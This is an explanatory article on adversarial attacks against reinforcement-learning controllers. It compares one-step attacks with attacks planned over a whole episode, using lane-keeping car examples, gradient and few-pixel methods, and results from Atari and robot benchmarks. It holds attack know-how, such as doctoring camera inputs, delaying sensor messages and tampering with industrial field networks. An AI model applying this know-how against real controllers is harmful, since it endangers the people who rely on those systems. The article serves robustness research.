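# Sequential and non-sequential adversarial attacks on reinforcement learning: how they work and which is more dangerous

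## What makes an attack on reinforcement learning sequential?

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts learns to favour the actions that earn more. Researchers have trained controllers this way to play video games, drive cars, move robots and manage energy use. An adversarial attack is deliberate interference that makes the controller fail. An attacker might alter the camera image that a car steers by, or change the steering command on its way to the wheels. Because a controller acts many times in a row, the attacker has many chances to interfere. Some attackers treat each chance separately, while others plan ahead and use one piece of interference to set up the next. Researchers usually call the planned kind of attack "sequential", but they also use that word for several other things.

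### A car that keeps its lane

A car's controller might have the single job of keeping the car in its lane. Several times a second, it receives a camera image and sets a steering angle. Each of these rounds is a *time step*, and one complete drive is an *episode*. The *state* is the full situation at a given step, including the car's position, direction and speed, the bend of the road, and the other traffic. The *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the controller, here the camera image. The *action* is the steering angle. The *reward* might be one point for every step the car spends near the middle of the lane, with a large deduction for leaving the road.

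Ilahi, Usama and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe this cycle as a Markov decision process. At each step the controller observes the state and acts, then observes its reward and the next state. The next state depends only on the current state, the action and chance. A camera captures only part of the scene, so Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, use a partially observable version, which distinguishes the state from what the controller observes. Many attacks exploit this difference. For example, a doctored image changes what the controller receives without changing the car's position.

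A *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. It is usually a neural network, whose internal numbers, the parameters, come out of training. The *victim policy* is a policy that has finished training and now faces an attacker. (Tampering with the training itself is a separate problem.) Training aims at a high *return*, the sum of the rewards over an episode:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

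The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of rewards further in the future. With γ = 0.99, a point earned 100 steps from now counts as about 0.37 points.

The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards if the policy drives. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the car first takes action a in state s, whether or not the policy would choose it, and the policy drives from then on. So Q(s, a) equals the reward for the first step plus γ times V of the next state, averaged over the random outcomes. On an empty, straight road, a brief swerve has a Q only a little below V because the controller soon recovers. Beside an oncoming lorry, the same swerve has a Q far below V, which makes the moment critical.

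### Perturbations and budgets

A *perturbation* δ is the change an attacker makes to an observation, action or message x at one time step, so that the victim receives x + δ instead of x. The attacker may look for the smallest δ that changes the victim's decision, or for the δ that changes it most within a size limit ε.

The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input, the L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed inputs, and the L0 norm is the count of numbers that differ. The same L2 limit can allow very different perturbations. Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, attacked policies that play the video game Pong from four grey images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1. Shifting every number by 0.01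 gives an L∞ size of 0.01 and an L2 size of 1.68. An L2 limit of 1.68 would also let an attacker turn two pixels from black to white, a change with an L2 size of about 1.41.

A *per-step budget* limits the perturbation at any one time step, but the attacker can still attack at every step. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) caps the L2 size of each perturbation, and *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) caps the L∞ size. A *total budget* can limit either the summed size of the perturbations or their number over all or part of an episode. *STA* (Xiong and Chang, 2026) limits the number of attacked steps. Its attacker starts a simulated drive with a fixed number of attacks, uses one each time it attacks, and receives the number remaining as part of its input.

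Under a per-step budget, a perturbation now doesn't reduce how much the attacker can perturb later. It affects later steps only because the car starts each step where the last one left it. Under a total budget, an attack at step 10 also uses up one that might have done more harm at step 50, so an attacker who ignores the future is likely to attack too early.

### Where an attacker can interfere

Most published attacks target observations. An attacker could alter these with malicious software in the program that processes a camera's pictures, or by interfering with the wireless traffic between a robot and its computer (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2019, *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*). As Schott and colleagues point out, a false observation affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the victim's action.

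An attacker can also let the controller choose the correct action and then alter it. In an example from Schott and colleagues, the controller chooses a steering angle of α, but the car steers by α + ε.

An attacker can carry out both kinds of tampering through the link between the controller and the plant, meaning the machinery it controls. *Baiting AI* (2026), on industrial installations, places the attacker in the field network, where small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers exchange signals with remote input and output modules. The attacker may control either device or the connection between them. Messages can do harm even when they are genuine. Xiong and Chang study an attacker who delays the data from one of a car's sensors, so that the policy is misled by combining a current reading with an old one. A system that matches sensor messages by their time labels alone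 does not check whether their contents belong to the same instant.

An attacker can also change the surroundings. Xiao and colleagues give the examples of a road's surface and the distribution of weight in a robot, and Schott and colleagues add the speed and position of nearby vehicles. The surroundings also include other players, and *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for controllers that rely on a learned model of their world, treats interaction with an opponent as an attack surface. Like changes to actions, changes to the surroundings can move the car without first fooling the policy, and every later state then follows from the altered one.

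### How many steps, and how much planning

Because of that carry-over, an attack can do lasting damage without any planning, so the duration of the harm does not reliably show how the attacker chose the perturbation. One bad steering command on an icy bend can ruin the next hundred steps even if the attacker considered none of them. *ARB4WM* cites timed attacks that perturb only selected frames and still degrade behaviour over a long horizon.

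The number of attacked steps doesn't show whether an attack is sequential either. In 2017 Huang and colleagues perturbed every frame that their game-playing victims received, but computed each perturbation from the current frame alone. Other attackers interfere only once. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts disturbances that the attacker chooses anew at every step with environment settings that stay the same for a whole episode, and puts slowly changing disturbances in between. An attacker who picks one setting per episode cannot adjust it as the victim's state changes, and may miss weaknesses that only a well-timed perturbation exposes.

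How many steps the attacker touches is thus one question, and whether each choice takes account of the attacker's other choices is another. Every combination of answers can occur:

| | The attacker interferes once | The attacker interferes at many steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Each choice ignores the attacker's other interference** | The attacker picks a level of road friction before the drive and leaves it in place | Huang and colleagues perturb every frame, each on its own |
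| **Each choice takes that interference into account** | An attacker with a single strike passes up a fair chance now because a better one may come | The attacker in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* maximises the harm summed over the drive, under a cap at each step |

The lower left cell is a narrow one, since an attacker with one perturbation has little to plan except its timing. The upper right cell matters most for what follows from the distinction. **An attack repeated at every step can still be non-sequential.**

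An example with invented numbers shows how much planning ahead can matter. Suppose an attacker can nudge the lane-keeping car left or right by the same small amount at each step. A left nudge takes 2 points from the victim, and the controller re-centers the car before the next step. A right nudge takes only 1 point but leaves the car at the edge of the road for one step, where a second right nudge would put it in the ditch and take another 50. Without that second nudge, the car recovers. An attacker who considers each step alone always nudges left and takes 2 points each time. An attacker who plans ahead nudges right twice and takes 51. Both have the same per-step budget and attack at every step they can.

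The planner has an advantage only because the road has an edge. If the controller recovered completely from every nudge, in either direction, before the next one, the two attackers would make the same choices. The benefit of planning must therefore depend on the system under attack, and above all on how long that system takes to recover from a disturbance.

### What researchers mean by "sequential"

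Tretschk and colleagues use "sequential" in their title in the sense of the table's second question. They trained a network to produce a series of perturbations that together serve a long-term goal, in their case making a Pong player aim for the centre of the opponent's line. In the same paper, they also use the word in a simpler sense. They write that the adversary in an earlier attack by Lin and colleagues "sequentially" perturbs the inputs from step 0 to step H − 1, so that the victim reaches a chosen state at step H. That attack also has a long-term aim, but here "sequentially" means that the adversary attacks every step in that range.

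He and colleagues prefer the word "temporal", by which they mean that each perturbation should depend on the ones before. They object that existing attacks that pursue future rewards, which most people would call planned, link each perturbation too weakly to the last. Their own method generates each perturbation from a history of earlier states, actions and perturbations. However, an attack can correlate its perturbations with past ones without planning ahead. Schott and colleagues list an attack by Korkmaz that carries momentum, a sort of running average of earlier directions, from one time step to the next, but still computes its perturbation from the current decision.

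The "online sequential attacks" of Xiao and colleagues compute a perturbation from a few frames and apply it to later ones, because computing a new one for each frame can take too long. Their summary table labels these attacks "Sequential". It labels another of their attacks "Independent", although that attack uses a network trained to minimise the victim's discounted return over the whole run. If "sequential" were used in the planning sense, the labels would be swapped.

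The word "independent" is also ambiguous. Xiong and Chang mention earlier work that models the contest between attacker and victim as a series of decisions, then in the next paragraph describe these methods as step-wise, with perturbations made independently at each step. In robust control, "independent" can describe the limits on the attacker, meaning that the worst disturbance allowed in one state does not restrict the disturbance allowed in another. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* sets out the standard algorithm for that case, which evaluates each disturbance by assuming that the worst disturbances will follow. The attacker therefore plans ahead even though the limits are independent. "Single-step" can also mislead, since Schott and colleagues use it for a method that takes one step along a gradient, which is unrelated to time steps.

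### A definition by what the attacker assumes

The planning sense of "sequential" is the useful one for comparing how dangerous attacks are. An attack is *sequential*, or planned, if the attacker takes its own earlier or later interference into account when choosing each perturbation. In a *one-step attack*, the attacker chooses each perturbation as if it would never interfere again, even if it attacks at every step.

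The value function makes this exact. Let V(s) be, as before, the victim's expected return from state s if everyone leaves it alone, and let U(s) be its expected return if the attacker carries on attacking. For attackers who want to lower the return, the best one-step attack picks the perturbation that minimises

reward now + γ · V(next state),

and the best sequential attack picks the one that minimises

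reward now + γ · U(next state).

The two formulas differ only in whether they use V or U. In the ditch example, V is almost as high at the edge of the road as in the middle, because the car would recover, while U is very low at the edge. Many one-step attacks are cruder than the formula with V and push for a different action without estimating how much harm it will do.

An attack can therefore look far ahead without being sequential. One of the attacks in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* uses the victim's own Q-function to find the change in observation that most lowers the expected return. A Q-function can account for rewards hundreds of steps ahead. But this one is based on unperturbed observations, so its estimates don't include the effects of later attacks, and the attack counts as one-step.

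Most attacks can be classified by asking whether the attacker would choose a different perturbation if it knew the current one would be its last. If so, the attack is sequential. Huang and colleagues' attack would stay the same. So would attacks that reuse a perturbation to save time or smooth it with momentum, because they use the past only to help calculate the current perturbation. An attacker saving its only strike for later would instead use it at once. *Temporally coupled* perturbations may differ only slightly from the perturbation at the previous step. An attacker who obeys that limit but otherwise does the most immediate harm is still making a one-step attack. The attack becomes sequential if the attacker starts shifting the perturbation early, towards where it will be needed.

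The definition is also useful in experiments because it doesn't depend on where the attacker interferes, the budgets or the number of attacked steps. An experimenter can hold all of these equal and vary only the planning. The definition also makes clear what extra work planning requires. The victim's training often produces an estimate of V or Q, but the attacker has to work out U for itself because U depends on what the attacker will do later.

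### How surveys sort attacks

Surveys of the field mostly don't sort attacks by whether they are sequential. Ilahi and colleagues (2020) organised theirs by which of four components an attacker targets, namely state, action, model or reward. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same four headings for work published mainly since 2021. Its summary table covers two dozen papers and has no column for planning. The columns list the training method, the test environment, whether the attack comes during or after training, whether the attacker has access to the victim's parameters, and which of the four components the attack disturbs.

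Wu and colleagues write that an attack may need several steps to show its effect, which makes attacks harder to design and evaluate. But the table has a single row for a paper by Lee and colleagues that contains two attacks on actions, one "myopic" and one "look-ahead". The myopic attack greedily does as much harm as it can at the current step. The look-ahead attack divides a budget unevenly over a stretch of time, saving more of it for the critical moments. The two attacks are identical in terms of state, action, reward and model.

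Schott and colleagues come closer to separating planned from unplanned attacks. They distinguish attacks that aim at a short-term divergence, a change in the victim's immediate decision, from attacks that aim at a long-term adversarial reward. But their categories don't match the split between planned and unplanned. They class the myopic attack as long-term because it works by lowering a Q-value, even though that Q-value assumes no further interference. They class the attack by Lin and colleagues as short-term because its perturbations come from an ordinary attack on the current decision, even though it predicts future states in order to lead the victim to a chosen one. Anyone comparing planned with unplanned attacks therefore has to check, for each attack, what the attacker was minimising and what it assumed about its own next move.

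## How do attacks that treat each step on its own work?

The simplest one-step attacks come from image recognition. By 2014 researchers knew that a tiny, well-chosen change to every pixel could make a neural network mislabel a picture. A policy that takes images as input is the same kind of network, except that it outputs actions instead of labels, so the same method works on it with almost no changes. At each step, the attacker finds the small change to the observation that would most disturb the network's output.

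### The fast gradient sign method

The standard tool is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues devised for images. For an observation x it gives the perturbation

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x)).

J is the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct one. The gradient ∇ₓJ lists how fast J rises as each input number increases. The sign function keeps only whether each entry in that list is positive or negative, so every input number moves by exactly ε in the direction that raises J. The method is fast because it needs only one gradient calculation.

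An attacker who alters a picture of a cat knows the correct label, but a frame of Pong doesn't come with a correct action. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) therefore assumes that the victim plays well and treats its preferred action, a*, as the correct one. The loss becomes −log π(a*|x), where π(a*|x) is the probability that the victim gives to a*. Raising the loss makes a* less likely.

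A two-number example shows the mechanism. Suppose a controller observes s = (0.3, 0.4) and chooses between steering left and steering right. The score for left exceeds the score for right by w·s, with w = (2, −1):

2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.2.

The difference is positive, so the car steers left. The attacker reduces the difference by lowering the first number and raising the second. With ε = 0.1, the controller receives (0.2, 0.5), the difference becomes 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and the car steers right.

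A smaller change would have been enough. Moving each number by ε lowers the difference by 2ε + ε = 3ε, so the action flips once ε exceeds about 0.2 / 3 = 0.067. In general, the threshold is the score difference divided by the sum of the absolute weights. Images are easy targets because they contain many numbers, which makes this sum large. If a policy reads 28,224 numbers with an average absolute weight of 0.01, the absolute weights sum to about 282, and an ε of 0.001 shifts the difference by 0.28.

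The method treats the policy as linear near x, though real policies aren't linear. An attacker can get a better approximation with projected gradient descent, which takes several small steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and stays within the budget throughout. *ACADIA* (Ali, Al Ameedi and colleagues, 2022) adds a random starting point and momentum to these steps. The momentum builds up over the steps for a single frame and resets to zero at the next frame.

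### The first experiments

Huang and colleagues tried the method on four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained victims with three algorithms, DQN, TRPO and A3C, kept up to three of the best policies for each pair of game and algorithm, and averaged the return over ten episodes. In many cases an ε of 0.001, with pixel values running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), cut the return by half or more. Policies from all three algorithms were vulnerable, and DQN policies tended to be the most so.

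A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one grey level in an ordinary 8-bit image. Nobody could see it, but it would also vanish if the image were saved in that format, so an attacker has to change the numbers that enter the network rather than the stored image.

Huang and colleagues also tested attacks that didn't use the victim's parameters. They computed each perturbation against a substitute policy trained on the same game, then applied it to the victim. These attacks did less damage than those with full access, and even less when the substitute was trained with a different algorithm. But in most games they still lowered the return considerably, especially at larger ε. Policies trained separately on the same game evidently share many weaknesses.

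### Aiming for the worst action

Making the best action less likely doesn't necessarily make a terrible one more likely. Suppose a car is approaching a stopped lorry, and its policy gives a 50% probability to braking hard, 40% to braking gently and 10% to accelerating. An attacker who lowers the probability of braking hard will probably get gentle braking, which may be safe.

Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, therefore raised the probability of the action with the lowest Q-value, here accelerating. Their attack tries several step lengths along the gradient, checks which action the victim would choose in each case, and keeps the perturbation whose action has the lowest Q-value in the true state. On two small control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a weak car out of a valley, it did more harm than the attack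 of Huang and colleagues, as did a cruder version that tried random changes and kept the most damaging one. Checking the resulting actions probably helped more than following the gradient, at least on tasks where the victim observes only a handful of numbers.

A steering angle can take any value, so there is no list of actions to search for the worst. The attacker can instead use the Q-function directly and look for the δ that minimises

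Q(s, π(s + δ)).

Here s is the true state and π(s + δ) is the victim's action after the tampering. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, pointed out that Pattanaik and colleagues had used the altered observation in place of the true state as well. That version looks for a situation that would be bad if it were real. For example, a doctored image of an icy road scores badly even if the action it provokes, slowing down, does almost no harm. Zhang and colleagues found the corrected form more successful.

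Some training algorithms, including the widely used PPO, produce only a value function V and no Q-function. Searching for the observation with the lowest V repeats the mistake in the icy-road example, and it barely hurt the PPO policies that Zhang and colleagues attacked on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker. For their Robust Sarsa attack, they therefore learned a Q-function from the victim's behaviour, with a penalty to keep its values from changing sharply when the action changes slightly. The attack is one step of policy improvement for the attacker, since the Q-function still predicts the return for a victim that acts undisturbed afterwards.

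### Changing the action as much as possible

An attacker can also do without any estimate of harm and simply make the victim act as differently as possible. Zhang and colleagues called this the maximal action difference attack. For a single steering angle it maximises

(π(s) − π(s + δ))² / σ²,

where π(s) is the angle the victim would normally aim for and σ is the spread of its random variation around that angle. When the victim chooses from a list, the attacker can compare the probabilities p and q of each action before and after the tampering. The attack in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective* (2025) maximises −log Σ√(pq), summed over the actions, which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they overlap less. On average it reduced the victims' reward by 18.67% more than the best competing attack. *CIVA* (2026), a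 study of attacks on policies that use a learned model of their world, classes this attack among those that treat each frame independently.

Estimating the harm makes attacks more effective against some victims but not others. Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran the maximal action difference attack and Robust Sarsa on another set of simulated robots. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes from both papers. All victims were trained using PPO with no added protection against attacks, and ε is the maximum L∞ size of the perturbation.

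| Source | Robot and ε | No attack | Maximal action difference | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Walker2d, 0.05 | 4,620 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Hopper, 0.075 | 3,168 | 1,505 | 779 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Humanoid, 0.075 | 5,271 | 1,140 | 1,036 |
| Qiaoben and colleagues | Walker2d, 0.15 | 4,491 | 902 | 1,299 |
| Qiaoben and colleagues | Hopper, 0.07 | 3,290 | 1,869 | 2,808 |
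| Qiaoben and colleagues | Ant, 0.15 | 5,861 | 1,648 | 413 |
| Qiaoben and colleagues | HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 7,102 | 1,799 | 339 |

In the first row, the largest possible change of action reduced the walker's return by about 3%, while a change chosen for its consequences under the same budget reduced it by 80%. But on Hopper, a one-legged robot, the stronger attack in one paper is the weaker one in the other. A value-guided attack depends on the quality of its Q-function, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a poorly learned one gives the attacker no useful direction. Anyone who tests a policy with only one of these attacks could easily think it safer than it is.

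Searching more thoroughly at each time step doesn't reliably help the attacker either. Qiaoben and colleagues attacked a policy that scored about 13,600 in the game Qbert by lowering the probability of its best action. Using one gradient step cut the score to 193, while using ten cut it only to 412. Both results are disastrous for the victim, and each is an average over just five episodes, but they show that disturbing an action more need not do more harm.

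Both types of attack are still in use. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its own attack with maximal action difference and with attacks that use the victim's value estimates to maximise either reward or predicted safety cost. According to the paper, maximal action difference can disturb a policy strongly without targeting safety costs.

### Changing only a few pixels

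An attacker can change a few pixels a lot instead of changing every pixel slightly. Huang and colleagues did this by limiting the L1 norm, the sum of all the absolute changes. For their inputs of 28,224 numbers, an ε of 0.001 corresponds to an L1 limit of about 28, enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white. In Pong, the best attack within this limit painted a false ball below the real one. For a given ε, L1 attacks reduced the return the most, and they worked nearly as well when computed on a substitute policy trained with a different algorithm. A false ball would presumably mislead any policy that has learned to follow the ball.

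The comparison favours the few-pixel attack, though, because that attack has more perturbations to choose from. Under the scaling that Huang and colleagues used, every perturbation within the L∞ limit also satisfies the few-pixel attack's L1 limit, but not the reverse.

In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) altered as few as one pixel per attacked frame, without access to the victim's parameters. They chose the pixels with a genetic algorithm, which tries out candidates, recombines the most successful and tries again, guided only by the victim's action probabilities. They attacked policies from four training algorithms on six Atari games, in frames where the victim was more confident than average. In Breakout, altering one pixel per attacked frame cut the return by more than half for all four algorithms. In Qbert, altering two pixels reduced a DQN policy's score from 10,000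 to 0. On most of the games, four pixels were enough to defeat the policies almost completely.

### What has changed since 2017

Later work extended the attacks from video games to robots, gave them better targets than simply making the agent avoid its best action, and produced policies that resist them. Zhang and colleagues attacked an ordinary DQN policy in Pong by changing each pixel by at most one grey level, and it went from winning every point to losing every point. A policy they had trained to keep its preferred action under small perturbations still won 21–0. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020), Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues trained policies that withstood perturbations up to five times larger than earlier robust policies could.

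The 2017 figures therefore describe undefended policies and shouldn't be generalized to all neural networks. However, *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) cites Korkmaz (2023), which still disrupted leading robust policies using directions of change that don't depend on the particular policy.

### How a few errors can ruin an episode

An attack on a few steps can do permanent damage if the agent can't undo the resulting errors. In Breakout, the player has five lives and loses one with each missed ball, so a few well-timed errors can end the game. Qu and colleagues reduced a DQN policy's Breakout score from 224 to 13.7 by altering one pixel in an average of six frames, about 1% of the episode.

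Other errors lead to more errors because they put the victim in unfamiliar situations. Researchers have studied this most closely in imitation learning, where a policy learns by copying an expert. For example, recordings of an expert driver contain few examples of steering away from a ditch, because the expert rarely drifts towards one. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) explains that a single mistake can lead to observations quite unlike those in the demonstrations, which makes further mistakes likely. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the same problem in current robot policies.

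Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each of 100 steps. If it recovers at once, it loses one step on average. If it never recovers, it loses every step from the first mistake onwards, or about 37 on average. While mistakes are rare, the loss without recovery grows with the square of the episode's length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes this quadratic growth to the learner's inability to get back on track, and proves that no algorithm can avoid it without further assumptions.

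These results apply only partly to reinforcement learning, because a policy that learns by trial and error makes many mistakes during training and practises recovering from them. But it stops visiting many bad states as it improves, and an attacker can push it into states it never reached in training.

Errors can also grow in a system that damps disturbances on its own, because whether they fade depends on the controller as well as the machine. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) studied systems in which disturbances die away exponentially fast, both when left alone and under the expert's control. They proved that in some such systems, any smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors that exceed its errors on the expert's own data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. The imitator's corrections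 make the deviation larger. In their simulation, sending no commands at all caused larger errors at first than the learned policies did, but smaller ones in the end.

### Why many wrong actions do no harm

The error often fades. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) attacked a Pong policy with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.001. Perturbing only every tenth frame had little effect, since the policy had nine clean frames to recover. When they reused each perturbation on the next nine frames, the attack worked as well as one that computed a new perturbation for every frame, so perturbing every frame mattered more than fitting the perturbation to each image.

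Timing also made a large difference. Kos and Song next perturbed a frame only when the victim's value function exceeded a threshold, which in Pong tends to happen when the victim is about to score. This attack was much more effective than perturbing every tenth frame, though it used a similar number of perturbations per episode (about 120, against 125). Briefly moving the paddle the wrong way does no harm when the ball is at the far end of the screen.

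A flipped action may also be no worse than the original. Pong has six actions but only three distinct effects: up, down and nothing. An attack that replaces one "up" action with the other counts as successful but has no effect on the game. More often, the actions differ but lead to almost the same return. Oikarinen and colleagues account for this in their robust training by penalising a possible flip in proportion to the gap between the two Q-values, so a swap between equally good actions adds no penalty.

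Ordinary training shows how common harmless flips are. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* that in typical Atari training, a single update to the network changes the preferred action in about 10% of states. In Pong, the figure was still around 5% per update late in training, when performance had stopped changing. Duplicate actions explained little of this. Widening the gaps between Q-values reduced the flips considerably, which suggests that many were between actions of nearly equal value. An attacker chooses flips to cause harm, unlike a training update, but the share of actions an attack changes is still a poor guide to the damage.

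Forcing a wrong action can even protect the victim. Qiaoben and colleagues describe a small grid in which the routes to the reward and the penalty both require moving right from the same cell. An attacker who pushes the victim away from its best action at every step makes it less likely to move right there, and so less likely to reach the penalty. To do the most harm, the attacker would have to let the victim move right from that cell and interfere afterwards.

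## How does an attacker plan over a whole episode?

A planning attacker needs to know U, the victim's expected return if the attacks continue, but U depends on attacks that the attacker has yet to choose. Every reinforcement learner faces the same problem, because the best action now depends on what the learner will do later, and the standard methods for solving it also work for attackers. Since the victim no longer changes, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment and solve an ordinary Markov decision process of its own.

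### The attacker's decision process

Suppose the lane-keeping car is in the middle of its lane. Its policy steers right with 10% probability given the true camera image, and with 80% probability given a certain doctored image. Steering right takes the car to the edge of the road, so for the attacker, sending the doctored image is an action that moves the car to the edge 80% of the time.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, built an attack on this idea, using a result from their 2020 paper. The state in the attacker's decision process is the true state s. The attacker's action is a false observation ŝ from the set B(s), which contains every observation within the per-step budget. The victim responds to ŝ, and the environment responds to the victim, so the probability of reaching the next state s′ is

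P(s′|s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a|ŝ) · p(s′|s, a).

Here π(a|ŝ) is the probability that the victim takes action a after seeing ŝ, and p(s′|s, a) is the probability that this action leads from s to s′. The attacker's reward is the negative of the victim's reward.

For the best possible attack, U satisfies a Bellman equation, which ties the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

U(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) · [r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) · U(s′)].

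The reward r(s, a) and the next state still depend on the true state s, not on ŝ. To solve the equation, the attacker can start with any guess for U, put it into the right-hand side, use the result as the next guess, and repeat. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.99 about 460 rounds are enough to cut it to 1% of its original size.

In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) extend the construction beyond observations. They divide each time step into four moments, at which the attacker may alter the state, the observation, the action and the reward. An attacker without access to one of these can only leave it unchanged. The attacker's goal can also be something other than a low return, such as making the victim's actions match a chosen policy. In every case the best attack is a fixed rule without randomness,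 and the time needed to compute it grows only polynomially with the size of the environment and the victim's policy.

They computed such attacks on a 10 by 10 grid, where the victim had 20 steps to reach a goal while avoiding lava. The victim earned 1 point for each step at the goal and lost 20 each time it entered lava. The attacker could interfere only in two unmonitored corners. Without an attack, the victim scored 3. The best attack on its observations reduced this to −100 by tricking it into lava, and the best attack on its actions reduced it to −160. An attacker who could move the victim directly reduced the score only to 0, because the victim walked straight out of any lava it landed in.

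### Why the best plan is never worse than a one-step attack

A one-step attack repeated throughout an episode is a rule for choosing an allowed false observation in each state. The optimal attack is the best of all such rules. **With the same access and budget, it therefore does at least as much damage as any one-step attack, whatever state the episode starts from.** This holds even if the one-step attack uses momentum or randomness, because when a decision-maker can see the full state of a Markov decision process, some fixed rule without memory does as well as any more elaborate one.

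The two kinds of attack can still do equally well, as they would if the car recovered fully from every nudge. The result also applies only to the exact optimum, which an attacker can rarely compute for a victim that takes images as input.

Replacing U with V on the right-hand side of the Bellman equation gives the Q-guided one-step attack. This attack is one round of policy improvement, which replaces each action with the one that looks best if the old policy takes over afterwards. Here, the old policy is for the attacker to do nothing.

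A round of policy improvement never makes a policy worse in any state, so a Q-guided attack with an exact Q-function can't help the victim. Attacks that only push the victim away from its best action don't have this guarantee. To plan further, the attacker calculates the returns under the improved attack, uses them to improve the attack again, and repeats both steps until the attack stops changing. In a finite problem, this process ends at the optimal attack.

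### A worked example

Suppose a victim starts in state A, where an attacker can induce one of two errors. With error x, the victim loses 1 point and there are no further consequences. With error y, the victim loses 0.1 points and moves to state C. At C, the victim loses 10 points if the attacker attacks again, and otherwise recovers without losing any. Without an attack at A, the victim never reaches C. Future points count as much as immediate ones.

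| What the attacker assumes | Loss from x | Loss from y | Choice at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will not interfere again | 1 | 0.1 | x |
| It will also attack at C | 1 | 0.1 + 10 = 10.1 | y |

The one-step attacker chooses x and takes 1 point. The planner chooses y and takes 10.1.

The one-step attacker would also attack at C, where the 10-point loss is immediate, but it never brings the victim there. Policy improvement corrects this in the second round. The first round produces the rule "x at A, attack at C". The attacker then calculates the losses under that rule, finds that reaching C is worth 10 points, and replaces x with y.

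The planner may choose error y even if the second strike will probably fail. If that strike succeeds with probability p, the victim loses 0.1 + 10p on average from y, which is more than the 1 it loses from x whenever p is above 9%. But if the attacker may attack only one time step, the victim loses just 0.1 from y, so both attackers choose x.

Planning can reverse which action the attacker should push the victim toward. Suppose a victim goes left with 80% probability and right with 20%. Going right earns 5 points. Going left leads to a second choice, where the victim earns 10 points with 60% probability and nothing otherwise. Left is therefore the better option, worth 6 points on average. The attacker can shift each probability by up to 20 percentage points.

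An attacker who always pushes the victim away from the better option makes it go left only 60% of the time, and then earn the 10 points only 40% of the time. This lowers the expected return from 5.8 to 4.4. But the second attack makes going left worth only 4 points, compared with 5 for going right. The attacker should therefore push the victim left every time, which lowers the expected return to 4.

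This example follows a proof in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) that the usual one-step attacks, including Q-guided and maximal action difference attacks, can be suboptimal even when they achieve their own objectives perfectly.

### When the attacker needs a memory

The attacker's optimal rule depends only on the current state if the attacker can see that state, the victim has no memory, and the only limit is a per-step budget. McMahan and colleagues point out that such an attacker only has to remember what happened earlier in the same time step. In other situations, the attacker has to keep track of more.

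An attacker with a total budget has to know how many attacks it has left. In the worked example, an attacker at A should choose y if it has two attacks left and x if it has one. Xiong and Chang's attacker therefore receives the remaining number as an input. The value function becomes U(s, k), where k is the number of attacks remaining. In each state, the attacker compares leaving the victim alone, which keeps all k attacks, with attacking now, which leaves k − 1. A budget of 20 attacks gives the decision process 21 times as many states, because k runs from 0 to 20. If perturbations are temporally coupled, the attacker also has to remember the previous one, because it determines which perturbations are possible next.

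Planning an attack is harder when the victim has a memory. Many game-playing policies read the last four frames together, so an attacker who alters one frame before the policy stores it influences four decisions. To plan properly, the attacker has to track which of the stored frames it has already altered. McMahan and colleagues handle such victims by adding the history the victim remembers to the attacker's state. The attacker can still compute the best attack, but the number of possible histories grows quickly with their length. With 100 possible observations, there are a million different sequences of three.

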